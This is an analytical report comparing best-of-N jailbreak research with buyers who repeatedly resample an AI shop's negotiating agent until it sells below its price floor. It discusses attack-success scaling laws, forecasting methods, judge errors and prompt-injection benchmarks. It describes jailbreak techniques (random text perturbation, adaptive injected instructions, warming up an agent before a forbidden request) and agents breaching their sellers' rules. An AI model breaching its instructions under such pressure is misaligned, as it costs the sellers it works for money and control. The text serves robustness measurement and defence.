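Xu and Zhu's theorem about this cap is that a buyer running more negotiations should offer less in each. As the platform launches more negotiators, the best cap falls or stays the same. This requires that each further increase in q costs at least as much as the last, and that the best cap is not an extreme one, such as a cap that every seller accepts. With a dozen negotiators, a higher cap would mostly raise the price the platform pays in cases where it would have succeeded anyway.

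The reference market has 20 sellers. The lowest prices they would accept are spread evenly between about 0.48 and 1.52, with an average of 1, and filling the order is worth 1.4 to the buyer. A lone negotiator does best with a price cap of about 1.04, which gives a 53.9% chance of acceptance and an expected profit of 0.092. The best plan uses 13 negotiators, each with a cap of 0.648 and a 16.1% chance of acceptance. It fills the order 89.8% of the time and has an expected profit of 0.465. Contacting all 20 sellers earns slightly less, 0.444.

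Xu and Zhu also find that wider differences between sellers help a platform that can tolerate each negotiator failing more than half the time, because it can look for the cheap sellers. The same differences hurt a platform that needs most of its negotiators to succeed, because it has to pay enough to satisfy the expensive sellers too. A buyer that resamples one agent is like the first platform, since it can nearly always get an ordinary price at the end.

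These results come from mathematical analysis and simulation in which no language model negotiated, and they cover many different sellers and a single round. Xu and Zhu acknowledge that if failed negotiations could be retried at once and almost for free, running them one after another would do at least as well as running them in parallel. A buyer who resamples a shop's agent can retry in this way, so the figure of 13 negotiators doesn't apply. Cheaper negotiations still lower the price the buyer should accept, as when the reservation price fell from $88.79 to $61.

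The price differences also have different sources in the two situations. McMillan and Rothschild describe how hard it has been to explain why identical sellers would charge different prices once buyers search, because in many models competition or the cost of searching pushes every seller to the same price. Those sellers choose their prices, but a shop doesn't choose the random part of its agent's prices, so that spread can persist even when it costs the shop money. The shop could still respond to heavy resampling by raising the whole range. If most buyers paid close to $85, it might tell its agent to settle between $90 and $100, and customers who negotiate only once would pay more.

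### When sessions succeed or fail together

All the calculations so far assume independent sessions. Xu and Zhu tested what happens without that assumption, in a market with a somewhat wider spread of prices. With independent sessions, the best plan there was 14 negotiators with a 15.1% chance each and an expected profit of 0.519. They then added a common influence, such as a shortage, that makes all sellers more or less willing at the same time, while keeping each seller's own chance of accepting at 15.1%. With the correlation set at 0.7, the same plan earned only 0.042. Their profit formula implies that the share of orders filled fell from 90% to about 45%, because extra negotiators add little when sellers tend to refuse at the same time.

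A planner who knew about the correlation earned 0.169. This planner used 4 negotiators instead of 14 and raised the cap, which gave each negotiator a 36.3% chance of success.

Sessions with one agent have more in common than sessions with different sellers, because they share the same model, the same instructions and usually the same buyer's script, and differ only in their random draws. The formula still holds if every session has a 1% chance of a breach, as in the worked example. The random draw in one session doesn't affect the next, so 100 sessions give a 63% chance of at least one breach.

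Repeating sessions helps the buyer less when the 1% is an average over agents or scripts that differ. Suppose one script in ten makes the agent breach its floor in 10% of sessions, and the other nine never do. A buyer who picks a script without knowing which kind it is still has a 1% chance of a breach in the first session. But if the buyer uses that script 100 times, the chance of at least one breach is only 10%, because nine times out of ten the script never works. Xu and Zhu's formula gives a similar result, about a 14% chance of at least one breach in 100 sessions, for a 1% chance per session and a correlation of 0.7. That correlation is only an illustration, and the true figure for sessions with a shop's agent is unknown.

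Correlation also changes when the buyer should give up. If the sessions are independent and the rate is 1%, the next session is worth 25 cents no matter how many have failed. In the example with ten scripts, each failure makes it a little more likely that the buyer has a useless script. At a cent per session and with $85 in hand, it should abandon the script after 32 failures, but a buyer who wrongly assumed independence would never abandon it.

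A buyer in this position can do better by changing the script for each session. If each new script has its own one-in-ten chance of being the kind that can work, then 100 sessions with 100 different scripts bring the chance of a breach back to 63%. A language model can easily write a hundred versions of an opening message. This fails if the difference lies in the agent rather than the script. If an agent never goes below its floor, whatever the buyer writes, more sessions will not help, and the buyer would have to try a different shop. One of the main questions in research on repeated attacks is how such differences affect success rates across many targets.

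## How attack success grows with repeated attempts on language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from a chatbot trained to refuse. Chatbots sample their answers, so a request that fails 99 times can succeed on the hundredth. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each, far more than anyone seems to have published for a bargaining agent.

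### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The comparison with negotiation starts from an attack introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). Software takes a request that the model refuses, makes random surface changes that leave it readable, and sends it again. Another model judges whether the answer is harmful, and the software repeats the process with new random changes until an answer is judged harmful or the attempts run out. The software doesn't use failed attempts to choose later changes, so each attempt is as likely to succeed as the last.

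Hughes and colleagues tested the attack on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They measured the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. At 10,000 attempts per request, it was 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered only one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when it received each of them once and unchanged. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have long since replaced them. At NeurIPS 2025, Hughes and colleagues reported that the attack also worked on o1, an early reasoning model.

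On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack broke 41% of the requests within 100 attempts. The next 9,900 attempts added only 37 percentage points, leaving 22% of the requests unbroken. This slowdown suggests that some requests were harder to break than others. If all had been equally hard, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would mean a chance of about 0.5% per attempt, and the attack would have broken 96% of the requests by the 600th attempt.

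Hughes and colleagues found that the results for most models lie close to a curve of the form

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants that differ from model to model and log is the natural logarithm. The left side is zero when the attack breaks every request. When few requests remain unbroken, it nearly equals the share that remain. At an ASR of 89%, for example, it is 0.117, and the unbroken share is 0.11. A relation like this, in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another, is a power law.

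A curve through the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet results has a b of about 0.28, so halving −log(ASR) takes about 12 times as many attempts. On this curve, the success rate rises from 41% at 100 attempts to 64% at about 1,200, and reaching 80% takes roughly 12 times as many again. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text requests, though they tended to underestimate it for models that ended with high success rates.

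The random changes to the text accounted for much of the attack's success. On three leading models, 500 attempts with changes succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as 500 attempts with unchanged text. The changes also kept the attack working at temperature zero, where the success rate fell by 27.7 percentage points for one Gemini model but by less than one point for Claude 3 Opus.

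Success also depended on chance. When Hughes and colleagues took altered requests that had worked and sent them again at a temperature of 1, only about 30% of the answers were harmful. So the software had usually found wording that was more likely than most to produce a harmful answer, but that didn't do so reliably.

Some requests were much harder to break than others, and mostly the same requests were hard on every model. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each had needed, and for most pairs of models the rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. Such differences between targets, called heterogeneity, explain the power law.

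### How exponentials add up to a power law

As with floor breaches, if each independent attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. That probability shrinks exponentially, which in the long run is much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed the conflict and reexamined the data from the jailbreaking experiments. When they plotted each request separately, each followed an exponential, and only the average over requests followed a power law. They found the same pattern in small language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems.

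A hypothetical set of 300 requests shows how this can happen. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success on the 100 easy requests, 1% on the 100 medium ones, and 0.1% on the 100 hard ones. The table gives the expected number of each kind that have not yet succeeded.

| Attempts | Easy | Medium | Hard | ASR over all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 99 | 100 | 4% |
| 10 | 35 | 90 | 99 | 25% |
| 100 | 0 | 37 | 90 | 58% |
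| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 88% |

The average chance of success on the first attempt is 3.7%. If all 300 requests had that chance, the attack would succeed on 98% of them within 100 attempts, but it succeeds on 58%. Progress slows because the easier requests tend to succeed first, so the remaining ones are harder on average, even though no individual request becomes harder.

With only three kinds of request, the slow climb soon ends, because 10,000 attempts would break practically all of the hard ones. For the power law to continue, there must always be some harder requests left, with a few that have a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, fewer with one in 100,000, and so on. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1).

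This result also explains an exception in the original experiments, where the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the attempts allowed, so there were no requests with a near-zero chance of success to slow the rise in the average.

### Where the exponent comes from

A probability distribution called the Beta distribution makes the exponent easy to calculate. It describes quantities between 0 and 1, such as the chance p that an attempt on a given target succeeds, and has two parameters, α and β. The density at p is proportional to

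p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

and the average is α / (α + β). When α is below 1, the density is highest near zero, so many targets are very hard to break. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the targets' chances follow this distribution and that attempts on any one target are independent. Averaging (1 − p)^N over all targets then gives the share that N attempts leave unbroken:

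1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole (Γ(5), for instance, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). When N is large, Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), which leaves

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

A rough argument gives the same result without gamma functions. After N attempts, nearly all targets with a per-attempt chance of success well above 1/N have been broken, and nearly all those with a chance well below 1/N have not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of targets with a chance below 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of targets below a small value x is proportional to x^α, so setting x = 1/N shows that the unbroken share scales roughly as N^(−α).

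When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR, so this matches the curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their results, with α in place of b.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds is 0.4 / 4.4, or about 9%. The next table compares this case with one in which every target has that same 9% chance.

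| Attempts | ASR when chances vary (α = 0.4, β = 4) | ASR when every target has the average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | more than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | more than 99.9% |

(These figures use the exact formula. The approximation is already within half a point at 100 attempts, but at 10 it gives 33% instead of 41%.)

Breaking 95% of the targets would take 32 attempts if they all had the same chance of being broken on each attempt, and about 6,600 if their chances vary. For a given average chance, an attacker who repeats independent attempts does best when all targets have equal chances, because any variation leaves more targets unbroken from the second attempt onward.

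The smaller α is, the slower the growth. Ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the unbroken targets still unbroken when α is 0.4, and 63% when it is 0.2. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small α means fast growth, but their formulas show the opposite.)

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues used the formula to build SABER, a method for testers who can run only 100 attempts per target but want to forecast attack success at 1,000.

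A simpler method uses each target's success rate over the 100 attempts to calculate the chance of at least one success in 1,000, then averages the results. This usually underestimates the success rate at 1,000 attempts because it treats every target that survived the 100 attempts as unbreakable. A target with a 0.5% chance of breaking per attempt survives 100 attempts 61% of the time, but survives 1,000 less than 1% of the time.

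SABER instead fits one Beta distribution to the success counts of all the targets together, so many of the targets with no successes count as having a small chance of success rather than none. To predict the share of targets still unbroken after N attempts, it multiplies the share measured at 100 attempts by (100 / N)^α. With α = 0.4 and 26% of targets unbroken after 100 attempts, it predicts that about 10.5% will be unbroken after 1,000.

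Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using 12 combinations of three kinds of attack, two target models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges. SABER's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and about six at worst, while the simple method's were off by 12.04 on average. The simple method's prediction was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in the other one the attack succeeded on every request. In one typical case, with random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the true success rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simple method predicted 77.2%.

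The method does not need many targets. When Feng and colleagues fitted it to only 40 of the requests, its average error rose to 2.9 points. But a fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. If the developer updates the model or an attacker finds better wording, someone has to measure α again.

The ranking of attacks with different values of α can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. An attack with α = 0.2 and β = 1 would break 17% of targets on the first attempt, nearly twice as many as the attack in the table above. It would still be slightly ahead after 10 attempts, with 43% against 41%, but well behind after 1,000, with 77% against 89%. This happens because its chance of success per attempt is high on the easy targets but very low on many of the rest.

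Feng and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini reversed as the number of attempts grew. On a single attempt, text written by a specially trained model did better than random changes. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two attacks after a change in the number and arrangement of attempts.

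### How mistakes by the judge add up

Repeated attempts increase the chance of a judging error as well as the chance of a successful attack. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 100 attempts against a model that never gives a harmful answer would still produce at least one false success on 63% of the targets. The calculation is the same as the one that gives a buyer a 63% chance of a breach in 100 sessions.

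The errors in practice can be larger than that. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sending unchanged requests many times seemed to succeed on 100% of targets when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and to 42% in an informal manual review, which is still high for an attack that only repeats the request.

Hughes and colleagues reviewed every answer their judge had flagged and removed the false alarms. This makes their success rates more trustworthy but probably made some of them too low. The software stopped working on a request once the judge reported a success, so a request with a false alarm counted as unbroken even though later attempts might have succeeded. They attribute the flattening of the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at high N to this.

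In the one set of experiments to test this closely, a judge's mistakes affected the height of the success curve more than its shape. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, had two automated judges read the same answers from a small model. One flagged 4.4% of them and the other 0.3%. In a human check of a sample, only 14% of the first judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's. The models' estimated resistance depended on the judge, but the same formula, refitted for each judge, described how success grew.

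### Whether the power law lasts

The power law depends on an endless supply of ever harder targets, and there are several reasons to doubt that real sets of requests have one.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider what happens when even the most resistant request has some minimum chance of success. They show that after many attempts the unbroken share is then proportional to

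N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where ν plays the same part as α and μ depends only on the most resistant requests. If the highest chance of a safe answer that any request can have is q, then μ = −log(q). When some requests are as good as perfectly safe, q is 1, μ is zero and only the power law remains. With a minimum chance of 0.1%, μ is about 0.001. The exponential factor is then 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. The curve would look like a power law for the first few hundred attempts, and then the remaining requests would fall quickly.

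In the experiments, μ depended on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. Without added attack text, success against small open models grew slowly, following a power law. With text from automated attack methods, it grew exponentially when the number of attempts, N, was high, because the added text raised the odds of success even for the most resistant requests. Against GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, success still followed a power law with the added text.

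Biroli disputes part of this. Any test uses a limited list of requests, and once the attack has broken nearly all of them, the curve for the whole list becomes the curve for the hardest one, which is exponential. In Biroli's data, smaller random selections from the list turned exponential sooner, as this explanation predicts. The change may therefore come from the list rather than the model. Halder and colleagues' comparison still seems useful, since they saw the growth speed up when they strengthened the attack. But a steep end to the curve on a few hundred requests doesn't show that the attack would succeed just as fast on an unlimited variety of requests.

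Biroli also objects that the exponent was never fixed. The experiments used 400 harmful requests and open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 10,000 random variations per request on two of the models. On one of these two, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. With an exponent of 0.1, making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of requests still unbroken by about a fifth, while with an exponent of 2 it reduces that share to a hundredth of its previous value.

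To explain this, Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve. Very small chances are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the attack eventually speeds up relative to a power law. When this formula was fitted to 100 variations and extended to 10,000, its predicted unbroken shares were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution on the two models. For the smaller model, the two distributions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

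These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and most of the tests added noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which only someone running the model can do. Still, the results suggest that it is reasonably safe to forecast tenfold beyond the data, but not a hundredfold.

The curve can also depart from the power law in the other direction. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the Beta method to an attack that succeeded on nearly every attempt against some targets but failed all 100 attempts against a large share of targets. A single Beta distribution did not fit these results without an additional group of targets whose chance of success was exactly zero. If such targets exist, the success rate levels off below 100% however many attempts the attacker makes.

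A test of 100 attempts per target can't distinguish a zero chance of success from a very small one. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of success, all 100 would fail 99% of the time. The same data may fit a curve that levels off, one that keeps climbing slowly, and one that later speeds up.

### Results for newer models

Recent tests of repeated attacks mostly concern prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and hopes the agent will follow them instead of its user's. These tests involve fewer attempts than the jailbreaking studies, but newer models.

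The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate is close to this at ten attempts but far below it at 100, presumably because the easy targets had already been broken. Other companies' models did worse, with rates of up to 92%.

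Attack success on the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in a graphical interface without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

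Newer models appear to resist such attacks better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model at that point on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

All the formulas above assume that the attacker repeats an attempt without learning from the results. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested an attacker that could revise its hidden instructions in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 web-browsing tasks. The original instructions worked on 0.5% to 4% of tasks across seven models. With revisions, the success rate was 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

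The result for GPT-5.5 is too high for repetition alone to explain. The original instructions had worked on 0.49% of tasks. At that average rate, 64 independent attempts could have broken at most 27% of tasks, and only if every task were equally likely to break. The revisions must therefore have raised the success rate. For Claude Sonnet 5, the starting rate was 2.05%, so repetition alone could have broken up to 73% of tasks, and we can't tell from its 30.7% how much the revisions helped.

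GPT-5.5 had a quarter of Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate on the first attempt, but after 64 attempts it had failed on more than twice as many tasks. The gap was wider for attacks that tried to make the agent change something in an application, not just give a wrong answer. These attacks succeeded on 28.5% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 7.9% against Claude Sonnet 5.

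## Where the comparison between best-of-N attacks and negotiation holds and fails

Resampling a shop's agent has much in common with a best-of-N jailbreak. Attempts are cheap. Hughes and colleagues reported a cost of $9 for up to 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o, which was enough to get harmful answers to half of the requests, and a negotiation between two small models costs less than a cent. Both the attacker and the buyer need only one success, whether a harmful answer or an item. A failed attempt loses little beyond the money spent on computing, since the model doesn't remember it.

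These similarities justify using the basic formula 1 − (1 − p)^N for both, but not applying the slow power-law curves from the jailbreaking studies to a buyer who wants one particular item.

### Prices come in degrees

The jailbreaking studies count each attempt as a success or a failure, so an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts at a request the model never answers gets nothing. In negotiation, running more sessions can lower the buyer's price even if the seller's agent never goes below its floor. In the worked example, ten sessions bring the expected price down from $90 to about $86.

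A success rate for a negotiating agent therefore means little without a stated price. In the worked example, 10.9% of sessions end at $86 or less, but only 1% end below the shop's floor. A buyer has an even chance of getting $86 or less within six sessions, but needs 69 sessions for the same chance of a price below the floor. Only a sale below the floor is comparable to a jailbreak, because the shop allows its agent to sell at $86.

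### Recognizing a success

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, distinguish coverage from selection. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, and it keeps rising with more attempts. Selection is picking out the right attempt. Without a reliable check, a program may have to return the model's most common answer, and more attempts don't help if that answer is wrong. A buyer has a reliable check because it can sort the offers by price, so it will find the $60 offer even though that offer is the rarest.

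The models that judge jailbreaks can give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the measured success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge's randomness. The exact figures are rough because they used a small set of prompts.

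A buyer's software can misread an offer too. The $60 might exclude delivery, or refer to a deposit or a used item. Software that compares only quoted prices would select these sessions, so its mistakes would accumulate with repetition, as a judge's do. But it can catch most of them by checking the item description and the checkout total before paying.

### One item and a catalogue

A buyer who wants one item faces a single concession probability. If it is 1% per session, every ten further sessions reduce the chance of still having no concession by about a tenth, however many have already failed. The power law arises only from averaging over targets with different probabilities, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for jailbreaks.

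For comparison, suppose a shop lists 1,000 items at $100 each, with an $80 floor. The average chance of a breach is again 1% per session, but it varies between items according to a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 39.6. About 300 items then have a chance above 1%, and about 300 have a chance below 0.1%. The value of α comes from the simulation by Feng and colleagues and is only illustrative.

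The table shows the buyer's chance of a breach on the single item and the expected number of catalogue items with at least one breach. In the last column, a rule outside the model makes a breach impossible on 300 randomly chosen items.

| Sessions per item | Single item with p = 1% | Catalogue of 1,000 items | Same catalogue, 300 items protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 10% | 87 | 61 |
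| 100 | 63% | 397 | 278 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 730 | 511 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 891 | 624 |

For the seller, the relevant curve is the one for the whole catalogue. If buyers run 100 sessions on each of the 1,000 items, the agent breaches its price floor at least once on 397 items. A seller who applied the single-item formula to the average breach rate of 1% per session would expect 634.

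The slower growth doesn't make the weak items safer. If the agent has a 10% chance of conceding on an item in each session, a buyer needs ten sessions on average to get the concession, and the next buyer has the same chance. Once buyers have worked out which items are weak and told each other, the catalogue average no longer describes their chance of getting a concession.

A buyer who picks an item at random, without knowing its breach probability, has the catalogue's 40% chance of a breach within 100 sessions. The same is true of a buyer who picks one of 1,000 shops whose agents differ in reliability.

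Shop items may also differ less than harmful requests do. HarmBench's requests cover very different harms, and models may resist some far more than others. A shop's agent may follow the same pricing instructions for every item, with only the name and numbers changed. If that makes its breach probabilities nearly equal across items, the catalogue curve would be close to the single-item curve, and a seller who expected a slow power law would underestimate the danger.

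### When a breach is impossible

If the checkout system rejects every price below the floor, a sale below it has zero chance of completing, whatever the agent writes. Bay and Yearick show that coverage then approaches 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of targets with no chance of success. If 300 of 1,000 items are protected, at most 700 can be breached.

This limit can take many sessions to show. A seller who fitted a power law to the results at 100 and 1,000 sessions per item would predict 776 breached items at 100,000 sessions, which is impossible. The correct figure is about 670.

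An item protected by a minimum price can still sell at the bottom of its ordinary range. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated business for a year and bargain with suppliers, includes sellers whose code never accepts a price below a hidden minimum. Repeated sessions can bring the buyer closer to that minimum but never below it.

The protection covers only what the rule checks. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as customer-service agents for a simulated retailer, with another model playing a customer who pushed for forbidden actions. Fixed checks on the agent's proposed actions lowered the average failure rate only from 39% to 31%. Some of these failures were not breaches, because the count also included agents that refused a legitimate request at the end. The checks could use the database and the details of the proposed action, but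 they could miss violations that showed only in the conversation. Comparing a sale price with a floor is easier, but that rule wouldn't stop the agent from adding a free accessory worth $30 unless it counted the accessory too.

### From an offer to a sale

A best-of-N attack succeeds as soon as the model writes a harmful answer, but a buyer who gets an offer of $60 still needs the shop to take the payment and send the item. The checkout may reject the price or an employee may cancel the order, and whether the shop must honour the offer is a legal question.

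Suppose the shop cancels half of its $60 sales at random. The chance of a completed breach then falls to 0.5% per session, and the chance of at least one in 100 sessions falls from 63% to 39%. The buyer can make up for this by running more sessions, unless the shop cancels every such sale. The shop is also more likely to notice a sale at $60 than one at $86, so a buyer who always takes the lowest offer tends to choose the one the shop is most likely to cancel.

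A test of a negotiating agent should therefore look at what the agent does as well as what it writes. Hashemi Rad and colleagues check whether the agent took a forbidden action and whether the database ended up in the right state. An agent that promised a forbidden refund but never issued it would not fail these checks because of the promise alone. Similarly, a shop whose agent only quotes prices could count completed orders.

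Sessions can also have side effects that jailbreak attempts usually don't. A session may put an item on hold, add a note to the customer's account or pass the conversation to an employee. An employee who receives several nearly identical conversations may recognize the pattern. If a hold makes the stock look low, the agent may become less willing to give discounts, so the sessions are no longer independent. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the program adds each supplier's past deals to the prompt of the agent that plays that supplier, so a new session starts with that history.

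Failed sessions may therefore hurt the buyer beyond the tokens they use, and they burden the seller too. Xu and Zhu recommend limiting how often agents contact sellers.

### Varying the opening message

Hughes and colleagues found that success grew faster with the number of attempts when they randomly changed the text each time than when they resent the same text. Varying the opening message may not have the same effect in bargaining.

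For a single item, a buyer who draws a new opening at random each time still has the same chance of a concession in every session, equal to the average over all the openings. The chance of getting at least one concession still approaches 1 exponentially as sessions are added, and it rises faster only if the new openings work better on average.

In a catalogue, the effect of mixing openings depends on why the items differ in their chance of a breach. If they differ only because a single opening works on some items and not on others, mixing openings would give every item the same 1% chance per session, and 100 sessions per item would produce a breach on 634 items instead of 397. If the differences come from the items themselves, perhaps because the shop gives stricter instructions for some of them, mixing would change nothing.

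The jailbreaking result may also have causes that don't apply to price negotiation. Random capitals and scrambled letters could make a harmful request look unlike those the model learned to refuse in safety training. An agent's price floor is usually a number in its instructions, and scrambling the buyer's message doesn't hide it.

The buyer's actions before asking for a concession may matter more than the wording of the request. In *TACT-Bench*, the average failure rate rose from 39% to 56% when the simulated customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task, and it rose for all six models. A commanding tone raised the failure rate by 6.5 percentage points for Mistral-Large-3, but the effect of tone varied between models. A buyer could start every session with a small honest request, though this would make each session longer and more expensive.

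### What a buyer learns from failed sessions

When the chance of a breach is unknown, each failure lowers the buyer's estimate of it. For a random item from the catalogue above, the expected chance of a breach in the next session after n failures is

0.4 / (40 + n)

The estimated chance that the next session produces a concession starts at 1% and falls to 0.29% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. A buyer who holds an $85 offer should give up after 960 failures if each session costs a cent, or after 60 if each costs ten cents.

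A reseller who would be happy with any bargain in the catalogue should move on much sooner. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a program with many problems and a limited number of attempts solves the most by trying each problem once before returning to the failures, provided that attempts are independent and difficulties are unknown in advance. In the catalogue, 1,000 sessions spread over 1,000 items would produce about ten breaches. A reseller who stuck with each item until it produced a breach would get only about two, because a few hard items would use up most of the sessions. The paper's experiments covered coding, mathematics and other questions with checkable answers, but the proof doesn't depend on the subject.

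A buyer can also learn from failed sessions. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) formalizes this kind of learning for an attacker that tries to persuade a model. The attacker keeps its earlier messages, the replies and a diagnosis of what went wrong, while the model starts afresh each time. A buyer's software could do the same, and p would then change from session to session. If p were 1% for the first 20 sessions and learning then doubled it to 2%, the chance of a breach within 100 sessions would be 84%, compared with 63% with p fixed at 1%.

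The buyer can also learn about prices. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a supplier keeps the same minimum when a negotiation over the same product reopens, so the minimum can't be higher than the best price so far. The benchmark rewards agents that open the next negotiation at or below that price. A buyer can't draw the same conclusion about an agent that sometimes breaches its floor. If the floor is $80, one sale at $60 would wrongly suggest that it is $60 or less. Opening every later session at $60 might then lead to more refusals or lower the ordinary prices, but the worked example assumes neither effect.

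### The missing measurement

Liu and colleagues repeated negotiations, as did Anthropic's *Project Deal*, but neither reported the best price for each item. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain on a person's behalf, ran its scenarios with three seeds for two small models. Qwen3.5-9B obeyed planted instructions in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases across the three seeds, so one run can differ from another by about ten points. These are rates over many scenarios, so they don't show how much the outcome of any single scenario varied.

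No published experiment found so far resamples one negotiating agent and keeps the best deal, so the exponent for negotiation is unmeasured.

Measuring it would require a seller's agent with a fixed model, instructions and temperature, and a catalogue of perhaps 200 items with different prices and floors. A scripted buyer would negotiate for each item in 500 separate sessions, and the experimenters would record every final price from the order system. Unlike a count of breaches, these prices would also show how the buyer's best price improves with N on items whose floor is never breached.

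Feng and colleagues' simulations suggest that this would be enough data. With 159 targets, 50 attempts on each gave nearly as good an estimate of α as 1,000 did. The average chance of success was 9%, so an agent with a 1% breach rate would need roughly ten times as many sessions. More items would also help, because the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to their number. The 100,000 sessions would cost about $740 with two small models negotiating, and closer to $11,000 with a model like GPT-6.2 Sol on both sides.

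The experimenters should fit a distribution to the number of breaches on each item, as Schaeffer and colleagues do for jailbreaks, and calculate the exponent from that. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why the more obvious method, fitting a straight line to the success rate at different values of N on logarithmic scales, is unreliable. Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, but these points all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others.

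Running the experiment three times would separate the effects of wording and learning. The buyer would use one fixed opening in the first run and a new opening for every session in the second. In the third, it would also keep notes on its failures. Another 10,000 sessions on each of ten items would test whether a forecast from 500 sessions is accurate, and whether items with no breaches in those 500 are safe.

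## What single-session robustness scores leave out

Developers often report the share of test conversations in which an agent kept to its policy. For the agent in the worked example, that share is 99%. A seller can't tell from this figure alone how far below the floor the agent's prices can go, or how much the shop would lose to buyers who resample.

### Scoring repeated trials

Two measures extend such a score to several sessions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Researchers used it to evaluate models that write programs, where one working program out of k is enough. When a trial succeeds if an attack on the agent works, a high pass@k is bad. Pass^k is the chance that all k trials succeed, so it measures consistency. An agent that handles the same refund correctly in half of its sessions has a pass@2 of 75% and a pass^2 of 25%.

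If success means keeping to the floor, pass^k is the chance that all k sessions keep to it. The only alternative is that at least one session doesn't, so

chance of at least one breach in k sessions = 1 − pass^k

In the worked example, pass^100 is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the chance of at least one breach is 63%. This conversion works only if the test counts only breaches as failures. If it also counts failing to issue a legitimate refund, 1 − pass^k overstates the chance of a breach.

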